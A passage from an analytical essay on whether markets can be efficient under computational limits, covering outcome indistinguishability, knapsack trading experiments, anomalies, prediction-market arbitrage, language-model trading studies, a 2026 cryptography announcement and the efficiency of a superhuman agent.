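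In this version, the trader does not see the price before deciding what to buy. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a series of stricter standards. In the basic test, which *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) also sets out, an observer receives a question and an answer. The answer comes either from reality or from a biased coin that lands on yes with the forecast probability. The forecaster succeeds if no observer in a given class behaves noticeably differently in the two cases.

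At the next level, the observer also sees the forecast, as a trader in a real market would. At the level after that, she can ask for forecasts on other questions, and at the highest level she receives the forecaster's code. Dwork and colleagues show how to construct forecasters for every level, but prove that the stricter levels require more computation. For example, the standard construction for observers who see the forecast makes about 1/ε⁴ calls to circuits like the observers' own, compared with 1/ε² for the basic version. With ε = 0.01, that is 100 million calls instead of 10,000.

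### Observers with more computing power than the forecaster

Both the logical inductor and the simulator in the regularity lemma have more computing power than the agents they must satisfy. Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove in *Supersimulators* that a forecaster can sometimes satisfy observers much larger than itself. They note that this result was already implicit in the work on outcome indistinguishability, because an observer who reads the forecaster's code must be larger than the forecaster.

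Dwork and Tankala's *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), which replaces the earlier paper, gives the exact statement. For any function g that assigns a yes-or-no answer to each n-bit question, any whole number k and any ε > 0, there is a size s between n and n^(k^(O(1/ε²))) and a forecaster with at most s gates such that no observer with up to s^k gates can distinguish the forecaster's simulated answers from the real ones with an advantage of more than ε. If k = 100 and ε = 0.1, for instance, even an observer with s¹⁰⁰ gates has an advantage of at most 0.1.

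This works only for some forecaster sizes, which depend on g. Suppose half the answers are yes, no circuit with fewer than a million gates can predict them better than chance, and some million-gate circuit predicts them perfectly. Let k = 2, so that observers can have up to the square of the forecaster's number of gates. A forecaster with 900 gates that always says 50% satisfies every observer with up to 900² = 810,000 gates. A forecaster with 600,000 gates cannot do better than 50% either, but it fails because some of its observers are large enough to predict every answer. A forecaster with a million gates can predict every answer itself, so it satisfies all observers.

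For any given forecaster size, Trevisan and colleagues constructed a function that no circuit of that size can predict but a moderately larger one can. These examples seemed to show that a forecaster must be larger than its observers. Dwork and Tankala avoid them by fixing the function first and choosing the size afterwards. The diagonal argument uses the opposite order, fixing the forecaster and then choosing the events, so it does not contradict their theorem. The theorem guarantees a suitable forecaster for every set of questions, but not a single forecaster that suits them all.

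The proof is similar to that of the regularity lemma, except that the observers grow along with the forecaster. After each correction, the forecaster is tested against a new class of observers, so its size may rise to roughly the kth power of its previous size. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so there can be only a limited number of them. The process therefore ends with a forecaster in which even much larger observers can find no error large enough to correct.

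For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala put the upper limit on s at n^(10³⁰⁰). A circuit that stored the answers to all 2ⁿ possible questions would be smaller than this unless the questions were more than about 10³⁰³ bits long. For any questions people could write down, the theorem therefore does not guarantee anything better than a complete list of answers. The forecaster grows much less if the observers are only twice its size. Each correction then roughly triples its size, so 33 corrections multiply it by up to 5.6 × 10¹⁵.

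### Which questions the averages cover

A forecaster can meet these finite-size standards and still be badly wrong on particular questions. Calibration averages over all days with the same forecast, and logical induction does not count any finite set of losses. The regularity lemma and the supersimulator theorem average over randomly drawn questions. In the versions above, every n-bit question is equally likely, but the proofs work for any fixed distribution.

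Suppose an observer knows the answer to one question in a thousand and each share costs 50 cents. Her average profit over all the questions is 0.05 cents, far below a limit of one cent, but she gains 50 cents on each question she can answer.

The distribution could contain only trapdoor questions, such as ones about the factors of a product of two large random primes. The forecaster would then have to satisfy observers who see the product and try to work out the answer. The person who multiplied the primes has information that is not in the question, so these theorems do not limit what she can win.

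## Laboratory markets for hard problems

Economists need experiments, rather than theorems, to learn how people price a security when they have all the relevant data but struggle to work out what the data imply. Since 2004, they have had students trade securities whose payoffs depend on the solution of a knapsack problem, the NP-complete problem that Maymin used in his proof.

The classic laboratory tests of market efficiency use a different design, in which each trader has only part of the answer. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* describes an experiment that Plott and Sunder published in 1988, in which a security's payoff depended on whether the state was X, Y or Z. If the state was Z, half the traders were told it was not X and the other half were told it was not Y, so together they could price the security exactly. *Asset Pricing under Computational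 Complexity* (Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues, 2018) reports that prices in centralized markets of this kind reveal the combined information.

The paper explains why solving a knapsack problem differs from combining independent clues about a security. If each clue is right 70% of the time, the majority of 30 clues will be right about 98% of the time. But a trader who tries full knapsacks at random, in a problem that has 82 of them, has only about a 31% chance of finding the best one in 30 tries (the paper gives 5%, which appears to be an error). Even if she finds it, she cannot tell that it is the best.

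### One security for each item

Bossaerts and colleagues ran four sessions with a total of 78 students at the University of Melbourne. Each session had five rounds, each with a knapsack problem of 10 or 12 items. Participants saw the weight limit and every item's value and weight. They could try out combinations in a program that calculated the totals but did not show whether a combination was the best possible.

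At the same time, they traded one security per item for up to 15 minutes. A security paid one Australian dollar if its item belonged to the most valuable knapsack, and nothing otherwise. Everyone started each round with $25 and 12 shares, and nobody could sell shares they did not own. Every security had the same number of shares, so differences in supply could not explain differences in price.

The measure of difficulty starts from the greedy method, which adds items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing else fits. Meloso, Bossaerts and Copic (2006), in *Executing Complex Cognitive Tasks*, give an example with a weight limit of 7:

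| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 7 | 11 | 20 |
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The greedy method picks items 1, 2 and 3, which are worth 23, but items 1 and 4 are worth 25. We can find this better knapsack by trying each item as the first one in and filling the remaining space greedily. Fixing one item in advance is enough, so the problem has a Sahni-k, a measure of difficulty, of 1. A problem with a Sahni-k of 4 requires trying sets of four items.

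### Prices got worse as problems got harder

Bossaerts and colleagues scored the market by using the last prices in each round to fill a knapsack. They drew items at random until the knapsack was full, with a higher chance for items whose securities cost more. They then calculated the share of items that were correctly included or left out, and averaged it over 10,000 repetitions.

| Sahni-k | Number of full knapsacks | Market's score |
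|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 78% |
| 1 | 80 | 68% |
| 2 | 399 | 64% |
| 3 | 22 | 57% |
| 4 | 301 | 52% |

At least one participant always found the best knapsack, but prices never fully revealed it. In one round, a security that paid nothing traded at between 25 and 95 cents and ended at 60 cents.

For every problem, the rules were the same and everyone had complete data, so the falling scores are evidence that computational difficulty alone can make prices less accurate.

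The evidence that the number of possibilities doesn't matter is weaker. The problem with only 22 full knapsacks had worse prices than the one with 399. But the correlation between the number of full knapsacks and the market's score is about −0.4, and five problems are too few to tell whether this is due to chance. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) used eight problems and found that people working alone did worse when there were more full knapsacks.

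The hardest problem is also flawed because it has two solutions. Bossaerts and colleagues note the second solution, and the 2006 paper, which used the same 12 items, lists a different knapsack as the best. Both knapsacks weigh 1,300 and are worth 1,371, but they have only four items in common, so a participant who found the unlisted one would have been wrong about eight of the 12 securities. This ambiguity may be part of the reason the market scored only 52%, no better than the roughly 55% expected from filling the knapsack at random and ignoring prices. Without this problem, the scores still fall from 78% to 57%, but over only four problems.

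### Did the average trader beat the market?

Participants found the listed solution in 37% of their attempts, ranging from 60% on the easiest problem to 6% on the hardest. Bossaerts and colleagues gave each participant's knapsack the same kind of score as the market's. The average participant did better than the market on all five problems, and significantly better on three.

This comparison is unfair to the market because the random draws penalize prices that are right but uncertain. Suppose ten items have equal weights, and five fit in the knapsack. The securities for the five correct items trade at 80 cents and the other five at 20 cents. Picking the five items with the highest prices would give a perfect answer, but knapsacks drawn at random from these prices would score only about 73%.

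Earnings are better evidence that prices were inefficient. Participants who found the best knapsack earned $8.21 per round on average, compared with $5.11 for the others, and the highest earner on every problem had solved it. The market was therefore not efficient relative to its best solvers. *The Efficient Markets Hypothesis Does Not Hold* (2017), a working paper on the same subject, claims that the hypothesis fails when valuation is computationally hard. That is true on the logical reading of efficiency, but on the feasible reading it depends on whose abilities count.

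The solvers may have failed to correct the prices because they had too little money. A session with 20 people had 240 shares, and $25 would buy only a few dozen. The solvers also couldn't be sure they were right. In Murawski and Bossaerts's study, 31% of the participants who found the best knapsack on their first attempt missed it on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that most solvers did not realise they had succeeded, although more than two-thirds found the solution again.

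### Learning from prices

People who solve these problems alone seldom reconsider an item they added early on. To test whether prices helped, Bossaerts and colleagues looked at items that participants had wrongly added in the first two minutes. A 10% lower price was associated with an 11% higher probability that the participant later removed the item.

This may not mean that participants learned from the price. If an item is an obvious mistake, many people will sell its security, and many will remove the item from their knapsacks without looking at the market. Bossaerts and colleagues also report that the effect was stronger when the security traded heavily. But their coefficient for price is negative and their coefficient for price combined with volume is positive, which implies that heavy trading made the effect weaker.

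### Nearly optimal answers

In an experiment with no market, Murawski and Bossaerts paid 20 people according to the value of their knapsacks. Participants found the best knapsack in 37% of attempts, about the same rate as in the Melbourne market, but their knapsacks were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average. A full knapsack chosen at random would have been worth 85.3%.

In the market experiment, a nearly optimal answer could be almost useless. For the problem with a Sahni-k of 3, the greedy method gives a knapsack worth 97.8% of the maximum but is wrong about five of the ten items, so someone who traded on it would be right about only half the securities. Computational difficulty therefore matters much more in this design than it would to an investor who just wanted a good portfolio.

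Traders may also be able to help one another, because the 20 participants each tried only 3.6% of the possible combinations on average but together tried 42%.

### Markets against prizes

*Promoting Intellectual Discovery* (Meloso, Copic and Bossaerts, *Science*, 2009) used knapsack markets to test an alternative to patents. It compares invention to a knapsack problem because an inventor has to find the right combination of components. In four sessions, 62 Caltech students alternated between prize rounds and market rounds. In the prize rounds, the first to submit the best knapsack won $66. In the market rounds, everyone started with some cash and five shares in each item, and the securities paid about $66 in total.

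In the market rounds, 27% of students reported the right answer, compared with 17% in the prize rounds. But the market rounds were twice as long to allow time for trading. The experimenters also announced when someone had won the prize, after which the other students had no financial reason to continue. In two further sessions, Meloso and colleagues gave both systems equal time and did not reveal whether anyone had won until the end. The difference was then no longer significant.

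According to the 2006 paper, the prize did slightly better in those sessions, with an average of 28% correct against 21% for the market. But the researchers discarded about 30% of the answer sheets from the market rounds, mostly because they were blank, and only 3% from the prize rounds. Among the usable sheets, the rates were about 30% for the market and 28% for the prize. The experiments therefore suggest that the two systems work about equally well, and do not support the claim that markets are better.

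Prices in the original Caltech sessions were informative but noisy. For seven of the eight problems, securities that paid tended to trade at higher prices than those that did not. The exception was the problem with two solutions. According to the researchers' answer key, nobody in those sessions solved it. However, Meloso and colleagues write that every problem had a unique solution, so they may have marked some correct answers wrong.

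### Later experiments

How much difficulty distorts prices depends on which securities people can trade. In *Computational Complexity and Asset Pricing*, Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2019) replaced the separate securities for each item with a single carefully chosen one. Prices became far more accurate, and knowledge of the solution spread more widely. *Resource allocation, computational complexity, and market design*, the version published in 2024, reports three experiments and the same conclusion.

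According to the 2018 paper, traditional theory would predict the opposite. For example, a security that pays the value of the best knapsack does not reveal which items are in it, so one would expect it to convey less than a full set of securities. However, the researchers chose a security for each problem separately, and someone who did not already know the solution might be unable to choose a suitable one.

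Trading can also make a problem harder. Suppose several people with the same tastes and budgets are buying indivisible goods. If the best affordable combination is obvious, they will all want it, and there may not be enough for everyone. If it is hard to find, people who put in different amounts of effort will choose different combinations, and supply can match demand. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues tested this idea in *How computational complexity can restore general equilibrium in markets with indivisible goods*, which is still under review. Prices in their experiment consistently moved to levels at which the best affordable combination was hard to find, and some participants ended up with much better combinations than others.

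This result is relevant to the objection that worst-case theorems concern problems that markets rarely produce. In this market, at least, hard problems did not arise by chance, but the effect depends on indivisible goods and tight budgets.

Fattinger's *Trading Complex Risks* reports a more encouraging result for another kind of complexity. Participants traded assets whose dividends followed complicated probability distributions. Their individual decisions were noisy and the assets were overpriced, but the market still shared risks efficiently between buyers and sellers, and its outcomes agreed with theory. The results may differ because errors in estimating a probability partly cancel out, whereas many people make the same mistake in a knapsack problem by starting with the greedy method.

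### Small problems and small stakes

Overlapping groups of researchers ran all the knapsack markets with one security per item and reused many of the same problems. No independent team appears to have replicated these markets. The Melbourne sessions had at most 20 traders, who earned about $6 per round. Professional traders with more capital might correct prices further and would have more reason to check their answers.

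A more fundamental limitation is that these problems are hard only for people without computers. With 12 items there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and a laptop can check them all in well under a second. In the Caltech markets, the first trades took place after about 100 seconds, by which time anyone with a short program could have known what every security would pay. The experiments show what happens to prices when a calculation is too hard for most traders, but not whether such calculations arise in markets where traders use computers.

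## Evidence from traded prices

Most large traders use computers, so a mispricing that lasts in a real market must either be hard even for computers to find or last for some other reason. To test his prediction that markets become less efficient as price histories grow, Maymin needed a pattern that investors hadn't known about. He chose momentum rather than buying cheap shares, which people have always tried to do.

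Each month, an investor following the momentum strategy ranks shares by their returns over the past six months, buys the top tenth, sells the bottom tenth and holds both positions for six months. In 1993, Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman published the strategy's returns for three periods. Maymin compares these returns with the number of monthly share records in the standard US database by the end of each period.

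| Period | Return on momentum | Records by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1927–1940 | −6.56% | 125,000 |
| 1941–1965 | 3.65% | 459,000 |
| 1965–1989 | 5.10% | 1,753,000 |

The returns rise with the amount of data, but three numbers in random order have a one in six chance of doing so. Maymin also describes the first period as having no abnormal returns, but momentum lost 6.56% in that period, so an investor who bought the losers and sold the winners would have gained 6.56% before costs. That is more than momentum earned in either later period, so by this measure the largest pattern appeared when there was the least data.

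Maymin makes the sharper prediction that momentum should have become more profitable after the end of 1972, because the database then added Nasdaq shares, which more than doubled the number of companies. The table cannot show whether this happened, because 1972 falls in the middle of the third period.

Momentum is also easy to compute, since it only requires sorting stocks by their past returns. If traders overlooked it until 1993, it was because they hadn't thought of it or didn't believe in it, so faster algorithms would not have helped them, even if P = NP.

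### Patterns that fade and patterns seen in hindsight

Maymin cites a 2003 survey by William Schwert, who found that anomalies tend to weaken after researchers publish them. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They followed 97 published predictors of share returns and found that profits were 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that appeared in the sample only by luck would disappear as soon as the sample ended, so luck can explain at most the first 26%. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the patterns from the research.

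This evidence supports Maymin's claim that traders do not find every pattern immediately. But it equally supports Grossman and Stiglitz's view that information is costly, because the published patterns are simple rules that a student could check in an afternoon. No one could have published a pattern that was infeasible to find, so we can't use studies of published anomalies to estimate how many such patterns exist.

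Ian Martin and Stefan Nagel (2022) show in *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data* that patterns can appear even if investors have unlimited computing power. In their model, companies' profits depend on many characteristics, and investors do not know how much each one matters. They learn this from data using Bayes' rule and price every share at its expected value.

Suppose companies with large research budgets grow two percentage points a year faster than others, but investors initially estimate the difference at zero. They raise the estimate as evidence arrives, and until it reaches two points, these shares tend to do better than expected. An economist studying the whole period later will find that research budgets "predicted" returns. Nobody could have profited from this at the time, because the true figure seemed as likely to be below investors' estimate as above it.

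With only a few characteristics, investors quickly learn how much each one matters, and the effect is small. With about as many characteristics as companies, investors cannot learn this from the data, and tests done in hindsight will usually find predictable returns. More variables therefore produce more apparent anomalies, much as Maymin predicts, but this would happen whether or not P = NP.

We can distinguish hindsight from real predictability by checking whether a pattern continues in later data. McLean and Pontiff's predictors were still about three-quarters as profitable after the sample ended but before publication, so hindsight is not the whole explanation. Jegadeesh and Titman reported in 2001 that momentum had remained profitable in the 1990s. Martin and Nagel's model therefore doesn't explain momentum, but it shows that a growing number of anomalies is weak evidence of computational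 limits.

### Complex securities and bad loans

Dealers' valuations of the same complex derivative have differed by up to 17%. The calculation may have been too hard, but the dealers could also have made different guesses about house prices or how soon borrowers would repay.

Studies of performance are more informative. In *Complexity in Structured Finance* (2019), Andra Ghent, Walter Torous and Rossen Valkanov measured the complexity of mortgage securities from before the 2007–2009 crisis, using features such as the number of tranches and the length of the prospectus. Among top-rated securities, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with 18% more defaults. The more complex securities did not pay higher yields, so buyers do not seem to have realised that these were riskier.

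We would expect this whether banks had hidden bad assets in the way Arora and colleagues describe or had simply lied. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2015), by Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin, reports that sellers gave false information about the borrower's housing equity for 7–14% of loans. These loans defaulted about 70% more often than similar ones, and the pools that contained them were not cheaper. A buyer with accurate records could have discovered the false information by looking up each borrower's other debts, which takes very little computation.

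In a booby trap, by contrast, the seller describes every asset truthfully and hides only the pattern in how it arranged them. To find evidence of one, a researcher would need to know which kinds of loans the bank privately considered bad, and then check whether it had concentrated them in certain pools. None of these studies does this. A bank that could get away with false statements also had little need for a more elaborate method. The field evidence shows that buyers overpaid for complex securities, but gives no reason to think computational hardness was the cause.

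### Contradictory prices on prediction markets

Prediction markets provide a more direct test because their contracts have exact logical relationships. On Polymarket, a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of three candidates will win, the three "yes" shares together pay $1, so anyone who buys all three for a total of 98 cents is certain to gain 2 cents.

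Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for trades of this kind in markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped each account's purchases within windows of 950 blocks on the blockchain where Polymarket records its trades (about half an hour at two seconds a block, though they give it as about an hour). They counted a profit whenever the shares cost less than the set was expected to pay, and found $39.6 million in total.

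About $10.6 million of this came from trading "yes" and "no" shares in the same outcome, and $29 million from trading several outcomes of one event. Only about $95,000 came from trading across related markets, such as one on who would win an election and another on the margin of victory. To find related markets, the researchers had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections. Automatic checks reduced these to 374 candidate pairs. The researchers read these and found that only 13 were actually related.

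A stricter method gives a much lower total. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, count a profit only if a trader assembled a complete set within ten minutes, or bought shares and exchanged them through Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds. They find $1.12 million in all, and $291,424 for the year that Saguillo and colleagues studied. They leave out trades in the "yes" and "no" shares of a single outcome, because these are two views of the same order book. The $291,424 should therefore be compared with the $29 million, which is still about a hundred times larger.

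The larger figure includes profits that were not riskless. Someone who buys shares in one candidate at noon and in another 20 minutes later may profit only because prices moved in between. Saguillo and colleagues also counted trades that left out unlikely outcomes. The stricter method probably misses some deliberate but slower arbitrage, so the true figure is likely to be between the two. Even $40 million is about 1% of the more than $3.7 billion that people traded on Polymarket during the 2024 elections.

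#### How long the gaps lasted

Gebele and colleagues reconstructed the order books for a sample of hours in April and May 2026 and examined how long 624 gaps lasted. The 258 whose start and end they could observe lasted a median of about 16 seconds, but the other 366 lasted more than 50 minutes.

The long gaps persist because closing them ties up a trader's money, not because the calculations are difficult. If a set of "yes" shares in all the outcomes costs 98 cents, a trader has to buy the set and wait for the event to collect $1. Her gain is about 2%, which is a poor return if the election is a year away. If the "no" shares are too cheap, she can profit immediately. Suppose "no" shares in candidates A and B cost 60 cents each, and a "yes" share in C sells for 23 cents. Polymarket will exchange the two "no" shares for $1 and a "yes" share in C, so she spends $1.20 and receives $1.23.

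Traders can find either kind of gap with a few additions, yet the same order books contained 2,098 gaps that required waiting and only 36 that traders could convert at once. The difference therefore seems to come from the cost of tying up money. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, which suggests growing competition for the easy gains.

Price gaps between related sports bets were brief and small. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) recorded prices for 173 basketball games about every four or five seconds. A team that wins by at least two points must also win the game, so a bet on the larger margin should never cost more than a bet on the win. There were 290 violations of this rule, nearly all during play, with a median duration of about 16 seconds. A trader who put up to $100 into each would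 have earned $560 in total. In three-quarters of cases, there weren't enough shares on offer to spend the full $100. Only seven contradictions occurred within a single market during the month studied, and their median duration was 3.6 seconds.

Prices on different platforms differ for much longer. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) found that about 6% of a sample of more than 100,000 events had a matching or closely related market on another platform. Even in the most heavily traded cases, prices were typically 2–4% away from the level that would rule out arbitrage after trading costs. Before election night, prices for the 2024 presidential election on Polymarket and Kalshi differed by about 3 cents on average. Polymarket's contract depended on news organisations declaring a winner and Kalshi's on the inauguration, so a trader who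 bought on both platforms might have had to wait until January for her money.

Gebele and Matthes also simulate a trader who always chooses the matched pair with the highest yield, and calculate a return of more than 1,200% over 800 days. This figure may be unreliable because the largest price gaps are the most likely to involve contracts that are not really the same. For example, their method wrongly matched two bets on New York's temperature that used different weather stations.

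Checking every pair of events would have taken about ten billion comparisons, a large but polynomial-time task. Gebele and Matthes narrowed the search with software and used language models to check the remaining pairs.

All these contradictions are easy to verify once someone has found the contracts involved. The theorems about pricing related bets concern contradictions that may involve many contracts, and these studies didn't cover them. For instance, Saguillo and colleagues compared only two markets at a time and reduced each to at most five outcomes. Prediction markets may contain harder contradictions that neither traders nor researchers have found.

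### Trading with language models

If prices stay wrong because traders' reasoning is limited, making reasoning easier should correct some of them. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, examined this with about 159,000 headlines on US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price, using a version whose training data ended before the first headline. A strategy that bought the shares with good overnight news and sold those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

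With GPT-4, the strategy had an annualized Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) of 2.97. With GPT-3.5 the ratio was 1.66, and with most of the smaller, older models it was negative. So before costs, the market was efficient relative to most of the small models but not to GPT-4. Prices adjusted quickly to earnings reports and more slowly to news that needed more interpretation, such as directors' trades in their own company's shares.

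The GPT-4 strategy became less profitable over time:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices improved as more traders adopted language models, but they call the evidence only "suggestive". The largest fall, from 6.54 to 3.68, does not fit this explanation well, because it came almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022. The estimates are also imprecise. A Sharpe ratio based on three months of daily returns has a standard error of about two, so the fall from 2.33 to 1.22 could easily be chance.

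*ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a study by Chang and colleagues, who found that small investors' trades became more closely aligned with AI assessments of news after ChatGPT appeared. Before that, the assessments had aligned with the trades of short sellers, who are usually professionals. This suggests that language models helped ordinary investors interpret news, though it doesn't show how much prices improved.

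More reasoning does not always make prices more accurate. In a live test, *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that language models could beat the market, but not reliably without supervision, because they made mistakes in finding and interpreting data and in calculations. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports that more capable models behave more alike. In its experiments, this similarity reduced market risk when the models' shared reasoning was accurate, but was dangerous when they all relied on the same misinformation. Traders who use similar models may correct errors that people miss, but also make new errors in common.

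### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes their joint statement that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics" and "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, but they did not say which systems were affected.

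Bitcoin had already fallen before the announcement. The US National Security Agency had called earlier that week for a faster move to the newer standards, and rumours of a larger breakthrough had spread on social media. According to the Chinese news report *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (凤凰网, 2026), the price dropped to about $41,400 and recovered to $44,600 after the joint statement, still about 25% lower for the week. Tangermann gives a price of around $46,500 on 7 December.

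The price rose when the companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses, probably because traders had feared something worse. One rumour, denied by two OpenAI researchers, was that OpenAI had enabled ordinary computers to solve the relevant problems as efficiently as quantum computers. Borrowing by traders also made the fall larger. Exchanges closed $4.48 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, including $3.66 billion of bets on rising prices.

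Bitcoin depends on a function that is supposed to be one-way. An owner can quickly compute a public key from a private key, but nobody should be able to recover the private key from the public one. Anyone who did could spend the owner's coins. The bank Standard Chartered estimates that about two million bitcoins are in wallets whose public keys are exposed, according to 凤凰网. There is no public evidence that anyone has broken Bitcoin's cryptography.

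Suppose a coin is worth $60,000 if its cryptography is secure and nothing otherwise. If traders think there is a 5% chance that it is insecure, they will pay $57,000. If a new calculation raises this to 30%, they will pay $42,000, even though neither the mathematics nor the system's published rules have changed. On the logical reading of efficiency, the price should have reflected any weakness from the first day, whereas on the feasible reading it could change only when someone completed the calculation or others learned that someone had.

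The fall in Bitcoin is an imperfect example of this, because one relevant fact about the world did change. A thief can't exploit a weakness that nobody knows about, so a coin may keep its value until someone discovers the flaw. Even a trader with unlimited computing power who had always known about the flaw would have had to guess when others would find it. A contract that paid $1 if a mathematical statement was true would be a cleaner example, because its payoff would not depend on who knew the answer.

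A successful computation also affects an asset's price only if the asset's value depends on the result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. The attacks were substantial research advances but did not affect any system in use.

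Before the December announcement, the researchers who knew about the weaknesses had something similar to inside information. It does not quite fit Fama's categories, because what a company's directors know is usually about private facts, whereas anyone can read the specification of a standard cryptographic system. The researchers' advantage came from what their models had computed.

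## Whether a superhuman agent can be efficient on every question

An agent far more capable than any human would presumably be the first to do calculations like those that revealed the cryptographic weaknesses. Some people conclude from this that no human could predict the direction of the agent's errors on any question.

A comment on the Arbital entry that defines relative efficiency turns this idea into a short proof with two assumptions:

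1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. Predicting the errors that remain in an estimate is itself a task, and a superintelligence is by definition better at it than humans.

Suppose a human could predict an error in the AI's estimate. By the second assumption, the AI could predict the error too, and by the first, the AI would already have corrected it. So no human can predict errors in the AI's estimates.

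The first assumption is reasonable for an agent that wants accurate estimates. The second is harder to justify than it looks, because the proof needs the agent to be at least as good as the human in every case, not just better overall. Suppose an agent catches 99% of its own errors and a human critic would catch 5% of them. If they catch errors independently, the human will catch one in every 2,000 of the agent's errors after the agent has missed it. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* makes a similar point about chess. If your opponent is only somewhat better than you, you will usually lose, but you will recognize some of their blunders. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call a player efficient relative to you only if the gap is so large that you doubt your own analysis when one of their moves looks bad.

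A large enough gap between the agent and people may eliminate the errors that people find by thinking, but it doesn't help when a person knows the answer without thinking.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

The agent may be unable to find a better price than 50 cents for the security that pays one dollar if a published formula has a solution. But a person would have to solve the formula to profit from the agent's error, and she is less likely than the agent to solve it if she has less computing power and no special knowledge of the formula.

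She could also profit if the agent ignored how often similar formulas have solutions, but the agent can count past results as well as she can. The problem's difficulty therefore does not undermine relative efficiency, because it limits the agent's critics at least as much as the agent.

Humans might have a head start. If a university has already run its computers on the formula for a year, it may know the answer when someone first asks the agent about it. That advantage lasts only until the agent has done a similar amount of computation.

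### A bet on a hidden factor

Suppose a woman sets up a bet like the factoring derivative. She picks two random 500-digit primes and publishes their product, which ends in 7. The primes' last digits must then be either 3 and 9 or 1 and 7, and the two cases are about equally likely. She offers to trade a contract that pays $1 if the last digits are 3 and 9, and nothing otherwise. To settle the bet, she will reveal the primes, and anyone can multiply them to check.

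If the agent cannot factor the number, its best estimate is 50%. Suppose it will buy or sell one contract at 50 cents, and the contract pays $1 if the primes end in 3 and 9. A trader who knows the primes buys if they do and sells if they don't, so she gains 50 cents either way. After 1,000 such numbers, the agent has lost $500, because every contract it sold pays and every contract it bought is worthless. Its forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, since about half of all the contracts pay.

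The second assumption fails here because the woman can predict the agent's error without being better at any kind of reasoning. She multiplied two primes, which takes an instant, while the agent would have to factor the product. If the agent had picked the primes, she would lose money instead.

A sensible agent would not go on losing, because it would treat her willingness to trade as evidence. Suppose a share s of the people who trade with it know the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. If someone wants to buy, the probability that the contract pays is (1 + s)/2, and if someone wants to sell, it is (1 − s)/2. The agent breaks even by trading at these prices:

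| Share of traders who know the answer | Agent buys at | Agent sells at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10% | $0.45 | $0.55 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $0 | $1 |

If the people who know the answer can only sell, as banks do with CDOs, the agent can protect itself by lowering its price. If everyone who deals in these contracts knows the answer, the agent can only decline to trade. If only some traders know it, they still make money at the expense of the others, as in the lemon problem. With 10% of traders informed, each uninformed trader loses 5 cents on average.

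These defences protect the agent's money but do not make it efficient relative to the woman. Until she makes an offer, its estimate is 50%, and she knows whether that is too high or too low.

### Too little computing power, or just a secret?

One objection is that this is an ordinary secret. If the woman had tossed a coin and hidden it under a cup, the agent would again say 50% and she would again know the answer, but the agent's ignorance would have nothing to do with the limits of computation.

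The published number determines its factors, so an agent with unlimited computing power could work them out, and the woman's secret would give her no advantage. The same agent could not work out how the coin had landed. Her advantage in the factor bet therefore depends on both her secret and the agent's limited computing power.

A booby-trapped portfolio combines the two kinds of secret. A buyer with unlimited computing power could find the booby trap and infer which asset classes were lemons. But if the bank had placed its assets at random, its knowledge of the lemons would be like knowing how the coin landed, because no computation on the portfolio would reveal them.

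In practice, an agent that cannot factor the number can only guess at the hidden factor, as it would with the coin, and the same defences work in both cases. Unlike with the coin, the woman cannot change the factors after publishing the number, so strangers can bet on them without trusting her.

How much this matters depends on what "efficient on every question" means. If it means that no human ever knows something the agent doesn't, ordinary secrets refute it. So does a person who waits for the agent to forecast her lunch and then eats something else. Defenders of the claim probably mean that no human could do better with the same evidence. In that case the agent should also see the two primes, which removes the human's advantage.

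Complexity theory is relevant to a claim between these two, that an agent with all the relevant public data would be efficient relative to everyone. The claim is false if there are one-way functions the agent cannot reverse. The December 2026 cryptography announcement is a reminder that a function may seem one-way only because nobody has yet found a way to reverse it.

### Large families of linked questions

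An agent that answers many related questions may also contradict itself. An observer who notices a contradiction can profit from it without knowing which answer is wrong, so the agent is inefficient relative to her.

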